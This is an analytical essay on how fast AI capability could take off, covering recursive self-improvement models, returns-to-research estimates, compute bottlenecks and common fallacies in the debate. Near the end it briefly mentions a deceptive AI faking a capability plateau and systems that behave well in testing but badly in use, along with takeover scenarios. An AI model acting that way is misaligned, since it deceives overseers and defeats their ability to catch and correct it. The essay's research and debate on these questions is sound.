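His point about timing seems harder to answer. Somebody did build an almost critical pile before the first critical one, but only about an hour before. The claim that a slightly worse version comes first is about order, while the time people have between the two versions depends on speed. In the world with a thousand small improvements a year, the best system of 36 days ago was half as good as today's. In the world of doublings, getting from one level to the next takes two years on average, so the smooth curve leaves people less time to learn from the worse version.

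Soares thinks the word "discontinuity" misses the main disagreement. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reports that he expects different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to improve far more steeply than the old ones. His case doesn't depend on a single AI making sudden leaps as it learns. He says Google's search engine improved very steeply between not working and working at least a little, and that a new AI might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after coming online. Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one, not a jump during a single system's training.

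Both descriptions fit two crossing curves. Suppose the best existing approach improves by 10 per cent a year, and a new approach starts out a tenth as good but doubles in performance every year. The new approach takes nearly four years to catch up, and anyone watching it can see the change coming. When it catches up, the aggregate curve bends sharply but doesn't jump.

Now suppose the new approach improves a thousandfold every month. It catches up in ten days, and by the end of the month it is about a hundred times better than the old one. Both curves are still smooth, but anyone who checks once a month sees a jump. Christiano expects most new approaches to AI to attract attention and money well before they overtake the old ones, as deep learning did. That would make the first picture more accurate than the second. His claim is about how long new approaches stay behind, so the record of past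 technologies is better evidence for it than the general principle that worse versions come first.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main counterexample to smooth progress is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' brain technology, but far less than 10 per cent of their effect on the world. Natural selection favoured human brains that were good at making stone tools and outwitting other people, and those brains could also design nuclear power plants. He concludes that a fairly small change to a mind's design can make it better at an enormous range of things, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

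If he is right, the case is evidence about discontinuity more than about lumpiness. The effect on the world would be just as abrupt whether the human brain differed from the chimpanzee brain by one important change or by many small ones.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for being good at technology, science or passing on culture. Chimpanzees need other skills, so there may be simple changes that would make them much better at science but that natural selection didn't favor. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make their systems useful from the beginning. Issa Rice's wiki calls this the *Changing selection pressures argument*. It fits AI Impacts' data, in which metrics jumped more often when they measured something other than a technology's main purpose.

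Yudkowsky was not persuaded. It wasn't obvious to him why hominids' rapid gains in scientific ability should count for less just because evolution wasn't selecting for that ability. In 2021 he added that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, not that it would develop smoothly. That seems right, since Christiano's reply removes much of the evidence for a jump but the case for smooth progress still needs other evidence.

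Ngo divides the reply into two claims. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. If the claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15 per cent, though he considers the estimates very rough.

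He also doubts that evolution simply wasn't selecting for culture. Perhaps culture isn't very useful until a species can copy skills accurately. If each animal in a chain has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 animals on average. At 95 per cent it lasts for 20, and at 99 per cent for 100. The same arithmetic applies to a pile that is almost critical. Small, steady improvements in memory or attention could then make culture far more valuable within a short time, even if selection pressures never changed.

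Developers can also overlook simple ideas, as AI researchers did when they largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out. And even if developers want AI to be useful, their training may not select for usefulness. They may train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, as happened with GPT-3. They would then get abilities they hadn't selected for, much as evolution did.

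*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a discussion of Ngo's post, suggests a cleaner test, in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. If their progress would be much smoother than human progress was, Christiano's explanation is right. The comment slightly favours the view that it would be fairly similar. Nobody can run this experiment, but it separates the question of what evolution selected for from the question of how minds improve when something does select for technology.

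Quintin Pope (2023) gives a different reply in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in what an AI can do. Pope argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, leaving only a slight change in the mix of genes. Humans became far more capable once they could pass on what they had learned. AI training doesn't have the same bottleneck, because it stores what a system learns directly in the network. In another version of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope acknowledges that developers train each new AI from scratch. But they use small models to tune the process and then put most of their computing power into one large model, whereas the equivalent in evolution was spread over millions of separate lives.

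Pope gives a good reason not to expect the same cause to produce the same leap in AI. But AI could have bottlenecks of its own, and removing one might cause a similar leap.

### Two models with discrete pieces

The random-arrival model leaves out what innovations do and the order they arrive in. Two more detailed models include some of this, one of how neural networks learn and one of how a civilisation does research.

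*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why neural networks improve predictably as they grow. Their average error falls along a smooth power law, even though some abilities appear abruptly. The paper suggests that networks learn in indivisible pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and a network has either learned it or not.

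Some quanta are useful far more often than others. Suppose the *k*th most useful one helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If a network learns them in order of usefulness, the avoidable error left after *n* quanta is the sum of the later shares, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, doubling a network's size doubles *n*, and the error falls along a power law with exponent α. Extra data helps less, because a network needs enough examples of each quantum to learn it, and examples of the later ones are rarer. The exponent for data is therefore α/(α+1).

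Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with an α of 0.4. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but their average error fell smoothly as they got larger or trained for longer.

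With these settings, the most common subtask makes up about 35 per cent of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05 per cent. The most common tenth of subtasks make up 89 per cent, almost exactly the share of value that Scherer and colleagues found in the top tenth of German patents. The sizes have a tail exponent of 1/1.4, or about 0.7, so averaging wouldn't smooth them out if the subtasks arrived in random order.

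The curve is smooth because the networks learn the subtasks roughly in order of size. The first subtask removes about a third of the avoidable error, but by the hundredth, each new one removes less than 1 per cent of what is left. If the networks learned them in random order, the error would stay high until they learned one of the few very common subtasks, and then drop. So very unequal pieces can produce a smooth curve without large numbers of them averaging out, as long as the biggest come first. Researchers may also find many of the biggest ideas early, but unlike a network in training, they can't count on seeing the most useful idea most often.

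The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues studied seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The error of the six smallest fell along a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest didn't fit. If the theory is right, skill frequencies should then fall off with an exponent of 1.08. When they sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill, group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but isn't a precise test of it.

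"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also measures how well the models predicted individual words. For some words the error dropped abruptly at a particular model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. The paper suggests that most words depend on many quanta, but acknowledges that smooth underlying learning might be a simpler assumption. Some of the abrupt drops could also be noise.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. The paper's alternative, the domino model, gives the same exponent for network size and training steps. This seems to fit published results better, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes how networks scale.

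The bigger limitation for arguments about takeoff is that a quantum is something a network learns through an existing method, not an innovation in the sense of a new idea or method. The model shows that abrupt, unequal steps can add up to a smooth curve, but not how unequal the steps in AI research are.

Kokotajlo's *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, from 2020, resembles research more closely. It models a civilisation working on projects, each a list of different kinds of task. Finishing a project lets the civilisation do some new kinds of task and speeds up some old ones. The computer generates the projects, tasks and rewards at random.

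Progress in the simulation gets harder in some ways and easier in others. Easy projects get done first, and more distant ones need exponentially more tasks. Each finished project gives a random set of tasks new, randomly drawn speeds, and the civilisation adopts a new speed only if it is faster than the current one, so improvements get rarer as technology advances. But each finished project also makes other projects quicker and opens up new ones, some of them easy.

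The number of finished projects usually grew at a rate somewhere between exponential and faster than exponential. Sometimes it followed a clear exponential trend for a while and then shot up almost vertically. The same random discoveries usually raised the share of tasks that research had speeded up from 0 to 100 per cent in a jumpy but roughly straight line.

Kokotajlo expected growth to take off when research had removed the last few bottlenecks, but it took off even when he made a substantial fraction of tasks permanently impossible to improve. He also expected progress to slow down a lot if success didn't lead to more research effort, but near-vertical growth still seemed to appear. Most settings changed how long everything took but had little effect on the shape of the curve.

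He based these impressions on a handful of runs and did not compare the settings systematically. He worried most that the model probably contained major flawed assumptions he hadn't noticed, and also that the results might depend on probability distributions he had chosen in a hurry. He never saw steady exponential growth followed by stagnation, but thought this might be because he hadn't looked for it. The simulation gives each project a single list of required tasks, while real researchers stuck on one approach can often try another, for example by replacing some hard thinking with a brute-force computer search. Adding such alternatives would probably make progress smoother, because a single missing part would hold up fewer projects.

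## How small improvements can produce a fast takeoff

In the random-arrival model, innovations keep coming at the same average rate no matter how good AI gets. This assumption stops being realistic once AI does much of the research on AI. Each improvement then makes the AIs doing the research a little better, or lets a company run a few more of them on the same computers, so the next improvement comes a little sooner. This is recursive self-improvement, and it can make progress very fast even if every improvement is tiny.

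Economists often describe research with an equation from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research effort, then:

gain in A per year = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ measures the returns to research effort (it is unrelated to the arrival rate in the earlier model). If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress. If λ is lower, doubling effort less than doubles progress, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With constant effort, A grows by the same percentage each year if β is 0, and by the same amount each year if β is 1.

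While people do the research, L depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Suppose λ − β is 0.25 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or 1.19, so each takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 31 months instead of the 60 they would take at a constant pace. The table compares this with two other cases that start at the same pace.

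| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.3 months | 31 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.25 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |

When λ equals β, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays exponential. When λ is smaller than β, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's intelligence explosion may therefore never happen, even if machines can design better machines.

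Small steps are enough for all of this. In the accelerating case, each doubling could consist of a thousand improvements of 0.07 per cent. About five would arrive each day at first and about 26 a day during the tenth doubling, but their size would stay the same. Each is worth about four hours of progress at the original pace. Someone who measured only once a year would see a larger jump, with 12 doublings in the third year, or six years of progress at the original pace. That puts the curve five years ahead of its old trend, which is still only half of what AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

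Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite after 38 months, which can't happen. Something has to slow the process before then, but the slowdown could come well after the thousandfold gain.

Takeoff can be fast without accelerating, because its speed depends on the starting pace as well as the exponent. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the case that slows down would complete ten doublings in 25 months, sooner than the accelerating case above.

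*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the same dynamics with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if this pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

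### How abruptly the feedback switches on

These examples start when AI already does all the research. Sammy Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) also covers the period before that, and distinguishes how abruptly self-improvement begins from how strong it is.

Martin starts from an equation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose people supply a constant effort c, and resistance falls in proportion as intelligence I rises. Intelligence then grows at c × I, which is ordinary exponential growth. Once the AI can work on itself, the effort becomes c + I. Bostrom has this happen all at once, but Martin phases it in. His description amounts to:

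rise in I per unit of time = c × I + s × f(I) × I²

f(I) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d × (I − I_AGI)))

The function f is the share of its intelligence that the AI can usefully apply to improving itself. It follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and reaches one half at I_AGI, the level Martin identifies with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The parameter d sets how steep the curve is. If d is very large, f jumps from 0 to 1 at the AGI level, as in Bostrom's version. If d is small, feedback starts building well before that level and continues after it. The parameter s sets how strong the feedback is.

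In Martin's runs, a smoother onset made growth exceed the old exponential trend earlier, and AGI arrived sooner. With d at 0.5, AI reached the AGI level at time 1.5, in the model's arbitrary units, compared with after time 2 for an abrupt onset. Changing the initial effort or the level required for AGI mostly moved takeoff earlier or later without changing its shape. Changing s altered the speed of takeoff, which was much slower with s at 0.1, even when self-improvement began fairly abruptly.

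Martin also tried to reproduce Christiano's slow takeoff, in which a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. A smooth onset alone didn't produce this, but a smooth onset with strong feedback did (s = 5, c = 1, a starting intelligence of 1 and AGI at 3). He then scaled the results so that doublings without feedback take about 23 years, roughly as in today's economy. With a smooth onset, the next three doublings took about 9, 4 and 1 years. With an abrupt onset, they took about 23, 23 and 1. The "slow" takeoff therefore took 14 years to grow eightfold, and the "fast" one took 47.

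If the onset is abrupt, the second doubling in the equation above takes about 14 years instead of 23, because the switch comes partway through that doubling. This doesn't affect the result of Christiano's test, since there is still no four-year doubling before the one-year doubling.

In the same equation, a more gradual onset of feedback can bring AGI sooner but make the takeoff longer. With d at 0.5 and the other settings unchanged, AI reaches the AGI level after about 9 years, compared with 36 for an abrupt onset. It then takes 2.8 years instead of 2.1 to reach the point where the curve becomes vertical, because only half of the feedback has switched on at the AGI level.

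Part of the advantage of a smooth onset comes from how the comparison is set up. Both worlds begin at the same level of intelligence, but with d at 0.5, f is already 0.27 at the start, so intelligence initially grows 2.3 times as fast as in the abrupt case. The model therefore shows that early feedback makes AGI arrive sooner, but not that smooth takeoffs generally do.

Martin calls the model very oversimplified and says it would be "irresponsible" to apply it to the real economy. The settings he used for the Christiano test were, he says, only the second set he tried. He is less sure that s captures what people mean by takeoff speed than that d captures discontinuity. The model treats intelligence as a single quantity and assumes that self-improvement follows an S-curve, as he thinks most technologies do.

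Bostrom's equation also makes an assumption that favors rapid self-improvement. After the switch, the growth rate rises in proportion to I, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. This corresponds to λ − β = 1, four times the value in the earlier example. If improvements instead became harder to find in proportion to I, the I² in the equation would become I, and AI would only go from exponential growth to faster exponential growth.

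### What it would take to produce a jump

Self-improvement by itself doesn't make a curve jump. In the growth equation, even the growth rate changes gradually, and in Martin's abrupt case only the rate jumps. The argument for a jump also depends on the premise that self-improvement fizzles out below some threshold.

Yudkowsky's nuclear pile has such a threshold, at k = 1. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Below 1, the AI would add only a little to the progress people make. An AI that can improve only some of its parts might soon use up the easy improvements there, keeping k low until it could work on nearly everything. Progress could then look ordinary until shortly before it became explosive.

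*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar number for AI research by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1 they shrink. It needn't pass 1 at any particular level of capability, and it can do so before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying many more chips.

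Passing the threshold is therefore not enough for a jump. Fermi's pile, with a *k* of 1.0006, needed about 1,155 generations of neutrons to double its intensity. It did so in two minutes because each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If each generation of AI took three months, the flow of improvements would take about 290 years to double at the same *k*. A sudden jump would require AI to go well past the threshold at once, or each generation to be very short.

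Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first applies here too. People can do the parts of the work that AI can't, so an AI that would quickly get stuck by itself can still be useful in a research team. This makes a flat curve before the threshold less likely. The curve could still be flat if AI helped little until it could do almost the whole job.

A jump can also come from gaps between good designs. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the blogger niplav (2020) simulated an AI that searches a landscape of possible algorithms for a better one and then becomes it. The size of the region it can search grows with the square of its intelligence. If the nearest better algorithm is out of reach, the AI keeps its current one while its resources grow by 0.1 per cent per step. Eventually the search reaches a better algorithm, and intelligence jumps. Nine of the 14 runs had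 jumps after the first step. Four of these had one jump, four had two and one had three.

One jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. If the background growth represents Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, the jump equals six years of progress, which is too small to count as a discontinuity. If it represents world output, with a doubling every 20 years, the jump equals 80 years of progress, which is a moderate discontinuity close to the threshold for a large one.

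The simulation shows what could cause a jump but not how likely one is. niplav ran each case only once, on landscapes made by a method for drawing artificial mountains, and doesn't think the space of real algorithms looks like them. niplav rates the post's conclusions "highly unlikely".

### Are the returns to research high enough?

Forethought uses *r* for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is λ/β in the growth equation. With fully automated research, progress would speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

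People have done decades of research on algorithms, so *r* can be estimated before AI takes over the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared efficiency gains in image recognition with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. For comparison, the example with a λ − β of 0.25 has an *r* of 1.33 if λ is 1. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

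Forethought thinks these figures leave out some of the gains, because better training can combine with better prompting and with software that lets AI use tools, and because new abilities matter more than doing old tasks more efficiently. It therefore raises its best guess for *r* today to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which companies get no new hardware, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments.

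Takeoff speed varies greatly across that range. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, then under Forethought's formula an *r* of 2 makes each doubling take about 0.71 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take just over three months. An *r* of 0.5 makes each doubling take twice as long as the last, so ten take 85 years.

Even progress that slows with each doubling could be uncomfortably fast at first. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but if the first takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. Forethought considers such a fast start plausible because the computers that train an AI can then run a huge number of copies. It expects the equivalent of millions of top researchers by the time AI can do all AI research, or soon afterwards if the first such systems need a lot of computing power to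 run. It estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that the doubling time might fall to one or two months.

### Computing power and training time

The main objection to these estimates is that much of past progress may have come from computing power. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing the same computers may spend most of their time waiting to run them.

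Forethought answers that more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. They can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Millions of AI researchers could also design experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the results were clear. These workarounds would help, but progress would probably still be slower than if nobody needed them.

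Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also help only if computing power grows. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms A, whichever is smaller. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, but no further. Real algorithms do seem to have improved faster at large scale. One estimate they cite puts the gain at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. But this could be because researchers expected computing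 power to keep growing and looked for ideas that would use it. If computing power were fixed, they might look for different ideas.

Training takes time as well, often months for the largest models. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

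*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper on Forethought's website, casts more doubt on the most extreme outcome. For growth to become vertical, the time needed to build each generation of AI has to approach zero, and faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once that time couldn't shrink any further. But this limit may come too late to prevent a fast takeoff. In the example with a λ − β of 0.25, suppose each doubling requires a new generation of AI that takes at least a month to build. The first ten doublings already take longer than a month each, so the thousandfold gain still takes 31 months. After that, growth settles at one doubling a month.

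### Not yet self-sustaining

Forethought's *r* applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, when AI does only part of the research. They call acceleration self-sustaining if better AI can keep speeding up progress without more people or computing power from outside.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. The loop can then sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity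 by 15 per cent.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent Anthropic survey, staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

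Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 per cent. They also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, this would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent a point would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for settling whether the loop sustains itself.

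A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of inputs from outside. At 9 per cent per point, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If it stayed at 0.6, progress would eventually be about 2.5 times as fast as the same growth in people and computing power would produce without feedback.

A self-sustaining acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of the work much more than others, and so to cause growth spurts. They also think AI could get rapidly better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, without getting much better at the wider range of work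 that the economy depends on.

Other feedback loops could make up for a weak software loop. Better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where modelled output becomes infinite.

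In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group call their calibration very loose. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out but don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they can't rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long.

The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, and the group believes the return has been rising. If it had risen steadily from zero, it would now be about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

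## Arguments that slide from one claim to another

In the growth equation, improvements of 0.07 per cent can add up to a thousandfold gain in under three years. So any argument from the size of innovations to the speed of takeoff also needs a premise about how often innovations arrive. Many arguments about takeoff move from one claim to another and work only with an extra premise of this kind, which people seldom state. Five of these arguments are common.

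### "Innovations are small, so takeoff is slow"

The argument is that AI improves through many small innovations, each of which changes little, so takeoff will be slow. People tend to attribute it to Hanson. On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky described Hanson's thesis as being that these things "necessarily go very slow" because AI has to duplicate all the work of human civilisation. Hanson quotes the remark in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, but repeats there that he expects rapid change, only spread across the world instead of concentrated in one system. The people most likely to make the argument are those who have heard Hanson's view called "gradual" and conclude that they have decades.

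The missing premise is that small innovations arrive at a modest rate. Matthew Barnett gives a counterexample in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). Generative adversarial networks train one neural network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the pictures were nearly photorealistic. According to Barnett, no project leapt ahead by a huge margin during those four years, and each paper made minor improvements to the one before and used more computing power.

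The example is limited because it starts after the invention of the networks, which was arguably a large innovation, and because some of the gain came from computing power. Barnett also doesn't list the improvements or estimate their sizes. But it is a real case of a field changing drastically within a few years, and nobody can easily name a breakthrough that caused the change.

### "Progress is fast, so breakthroughs must be large"

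This is the same inference in contrapositive form. If small innovations always meant slow progress, fast progress would have to come from large ones. The inference therefore depends on the same premise about how often innovations arrive, and the face-generating networks are a counterexample here too.

The argument over AlphaGo Zero comes close to sliding from speed to lumpiness, because part of Yudkowsky's evidence was about speed and Hanson presented it as evidence for lumpiness. Yudkowsky himself wrote that one can get things that "look like FOOM" without self-improvement, so part of the slide may come from Hanson's reading.

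Inferring large breakthroughs from fast progress is sound if the number of innovations is limited. Suppose a field can test and adopt only ten improvements a year. If capability rises a thousandfold in a year, each improvement must have doubled capability on average. If the field can adopt ten thousand a year, an average gain of 0.07 per cent is enough. Anyone who makes this inference should therefore say how many improvements researchers had time to make.

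### "Progress is continuous, so there is time to react"

The reasoning is that if capability never jumps, a slightly weaker system comes before every dangerous one, so people will see the danger coming and respond. Scott Alexander's account of the 2021 debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, comes close to this. It describes slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve" and says it will leave time to prepare, to test AIs slightly below human level and to get governments on board. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson made the related forecast that concrete signs of problems would appear before it was too late, and he doubted that people had to coordinate anything big in advance.

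The argument works only if the time between warning and danger is longer than the time people take to respond. Suppose developers need three months to notice, understand and fix a fault. By the time they finish, the best system will be 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 1.7 times if it doubles every four months, and 8 times if it doubles every month, even though the curve is equally smooth in all three cases.

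Alexander himself gives a good counterexample. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about a slightly better benchmark score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The AI improves at the same rate in both years, but most people would notice only the later improvement.

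Time is also of little use if people don't act. Yudkowsky's example in the 2021 exchange was Covid, which came in smooth and locally predictable waves. He complained that regulators kept to their usual leisurely pace and that rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own vaccines. But Covid is also an example of people acting quickly, since the first vaccines reached the public in about a year, far faster than earlier ones had.

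Readers of Kulveit's essay argued about a middle case. One of them expected AI to go from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in a year or two, and thought the extra time would make little difference because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would stop anyone from pausing. Kulveit thought developers had a decent chance of stopping at around human level, perhaps because AI would get good enough at manipulating people to frighten them before it became generally intelligent. Another reader pointed out that a deceptive AI might fake a plateau at that level while it kept improving. They disagreed about how companies, governments and AI systems would behave as AI progressed, though none of them disputed the shape of the curve.

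Continuity does help safety schemes that use a weaker AI to supervise a slightly stronger one. Sammy Martin explains in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* that some of these schemes could work even in a very fast takeoff if the steps between systems are small, but would probably fail across a large jump. Barnett makes a similar point about AI systems that behave well in testing but badly in use. If each system is only slightly better than the last, developers can shut down the bad ones as they appear, and a failure would look more like a botched product launch than a sudden takeover.

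Martin nevertheless wrote that how long takeoff lasts in calendar time matters more than whether progress is continuous. A reader objected that continuity determines which research programmes can work at all, while calendar time hardly affects the choice between them. Both seem partly right. Progress in small steps makes a step-by-step method possible, but people still need time to carry out each step of the method.

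### "The curve is smooth, so no innovation was large"

Alexander makes this argument as a joke. Next to a graph of British economic output he writes, "Industrial Revolution? What Industrial Revolution?", because the line looks like a smooth exponential.

A serious version came up in the comments on his post. Some people thought the arrival of the GPT series of language models was surprisingly sudden. Barnett pointed out that the models mostly continued the existing trend in Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That is evidence against a jump on this metric. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-3 was therefore no great innovation, but that requires the further premise that the trend would have continued without it.

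The essayist Gwern Branwen attacked this premise. In his view, progress consists of "stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves in which each new method improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. His example was Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many games. Progress with this method had stalled before AlphaGo, and in 2021 programs that used it alone still played much worse than human champions. Yet one can draw a trend line through the older programs' ratings and say that AlphaGo merely continued it.

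Capability can grow smoothly even when a few innovations supply all the growth. Suppose each new method improves capability tenfold over three years and then yields no further gains, and researchers always find the next method just as the last runs out. If each method improves capability at a steady rate, four of them in a row will raise it 10,000-fold over twelve years, by a factor of 2.2 every year with no jumps. If researchers had missed one of the four, capability would have stayed flat for three years or longer.

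A change in AI methods after 2019 may be a real example. MuZero, which DeepMind presented that year, learned board games and video games by playing them. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, soon replaced systems like it at the centre of AI research. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doesn't think this change caused a huge break in measures such as benchmark scores. He was replying to another researcher who considered the two kinds of system wildly different in terms of safety, and he agreed that they can be very different in that respect. So benchmark scores can improve smoothly through a change of method that matters a great deal to people who have to make the systems safe.

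Alexander granted that Gwern had a good point but didn't see how it damaged Christiano's position that progress is gradual and predictable. He was right, because the stacked-sigmoid argument is about lumpiness, and a smooth curve remains smooth even if a few brilliant ideas produced it. To measure the size of an innovation, one has to estimate what the curve would have done without it.

### "Innovations are small, so no project gets far ahead"

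Hanson does make this argument. Its conclusion is about a local lead, meaning one project's distance from all the others, which is a fourth claim alongside lumpiness, discontinuity and speed. He describes the scenario he rejects in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In that scenario, a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software, applies it to its own system and quickly pulls ahead.

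In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) adds that the new method would have to work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working over many orders of magnitude of improvement. He puts the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent", but this estimate, like his figure in the 2008 debate, covers several claims at once, including that the AI's goals change radically.

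The argument is partly sound, because granular progress makes luck less important. Suppose two equally good projects each find about 500 improvements of 0.7 per cent in a year and keep them private. By chance, one will typically be about 32 improvements ahead, which is a factor of 1.25. If they each find about five doublings a year instead, they progress just as fast on average, but the typical gap due to chance is about three doublings, or a factor of 9.

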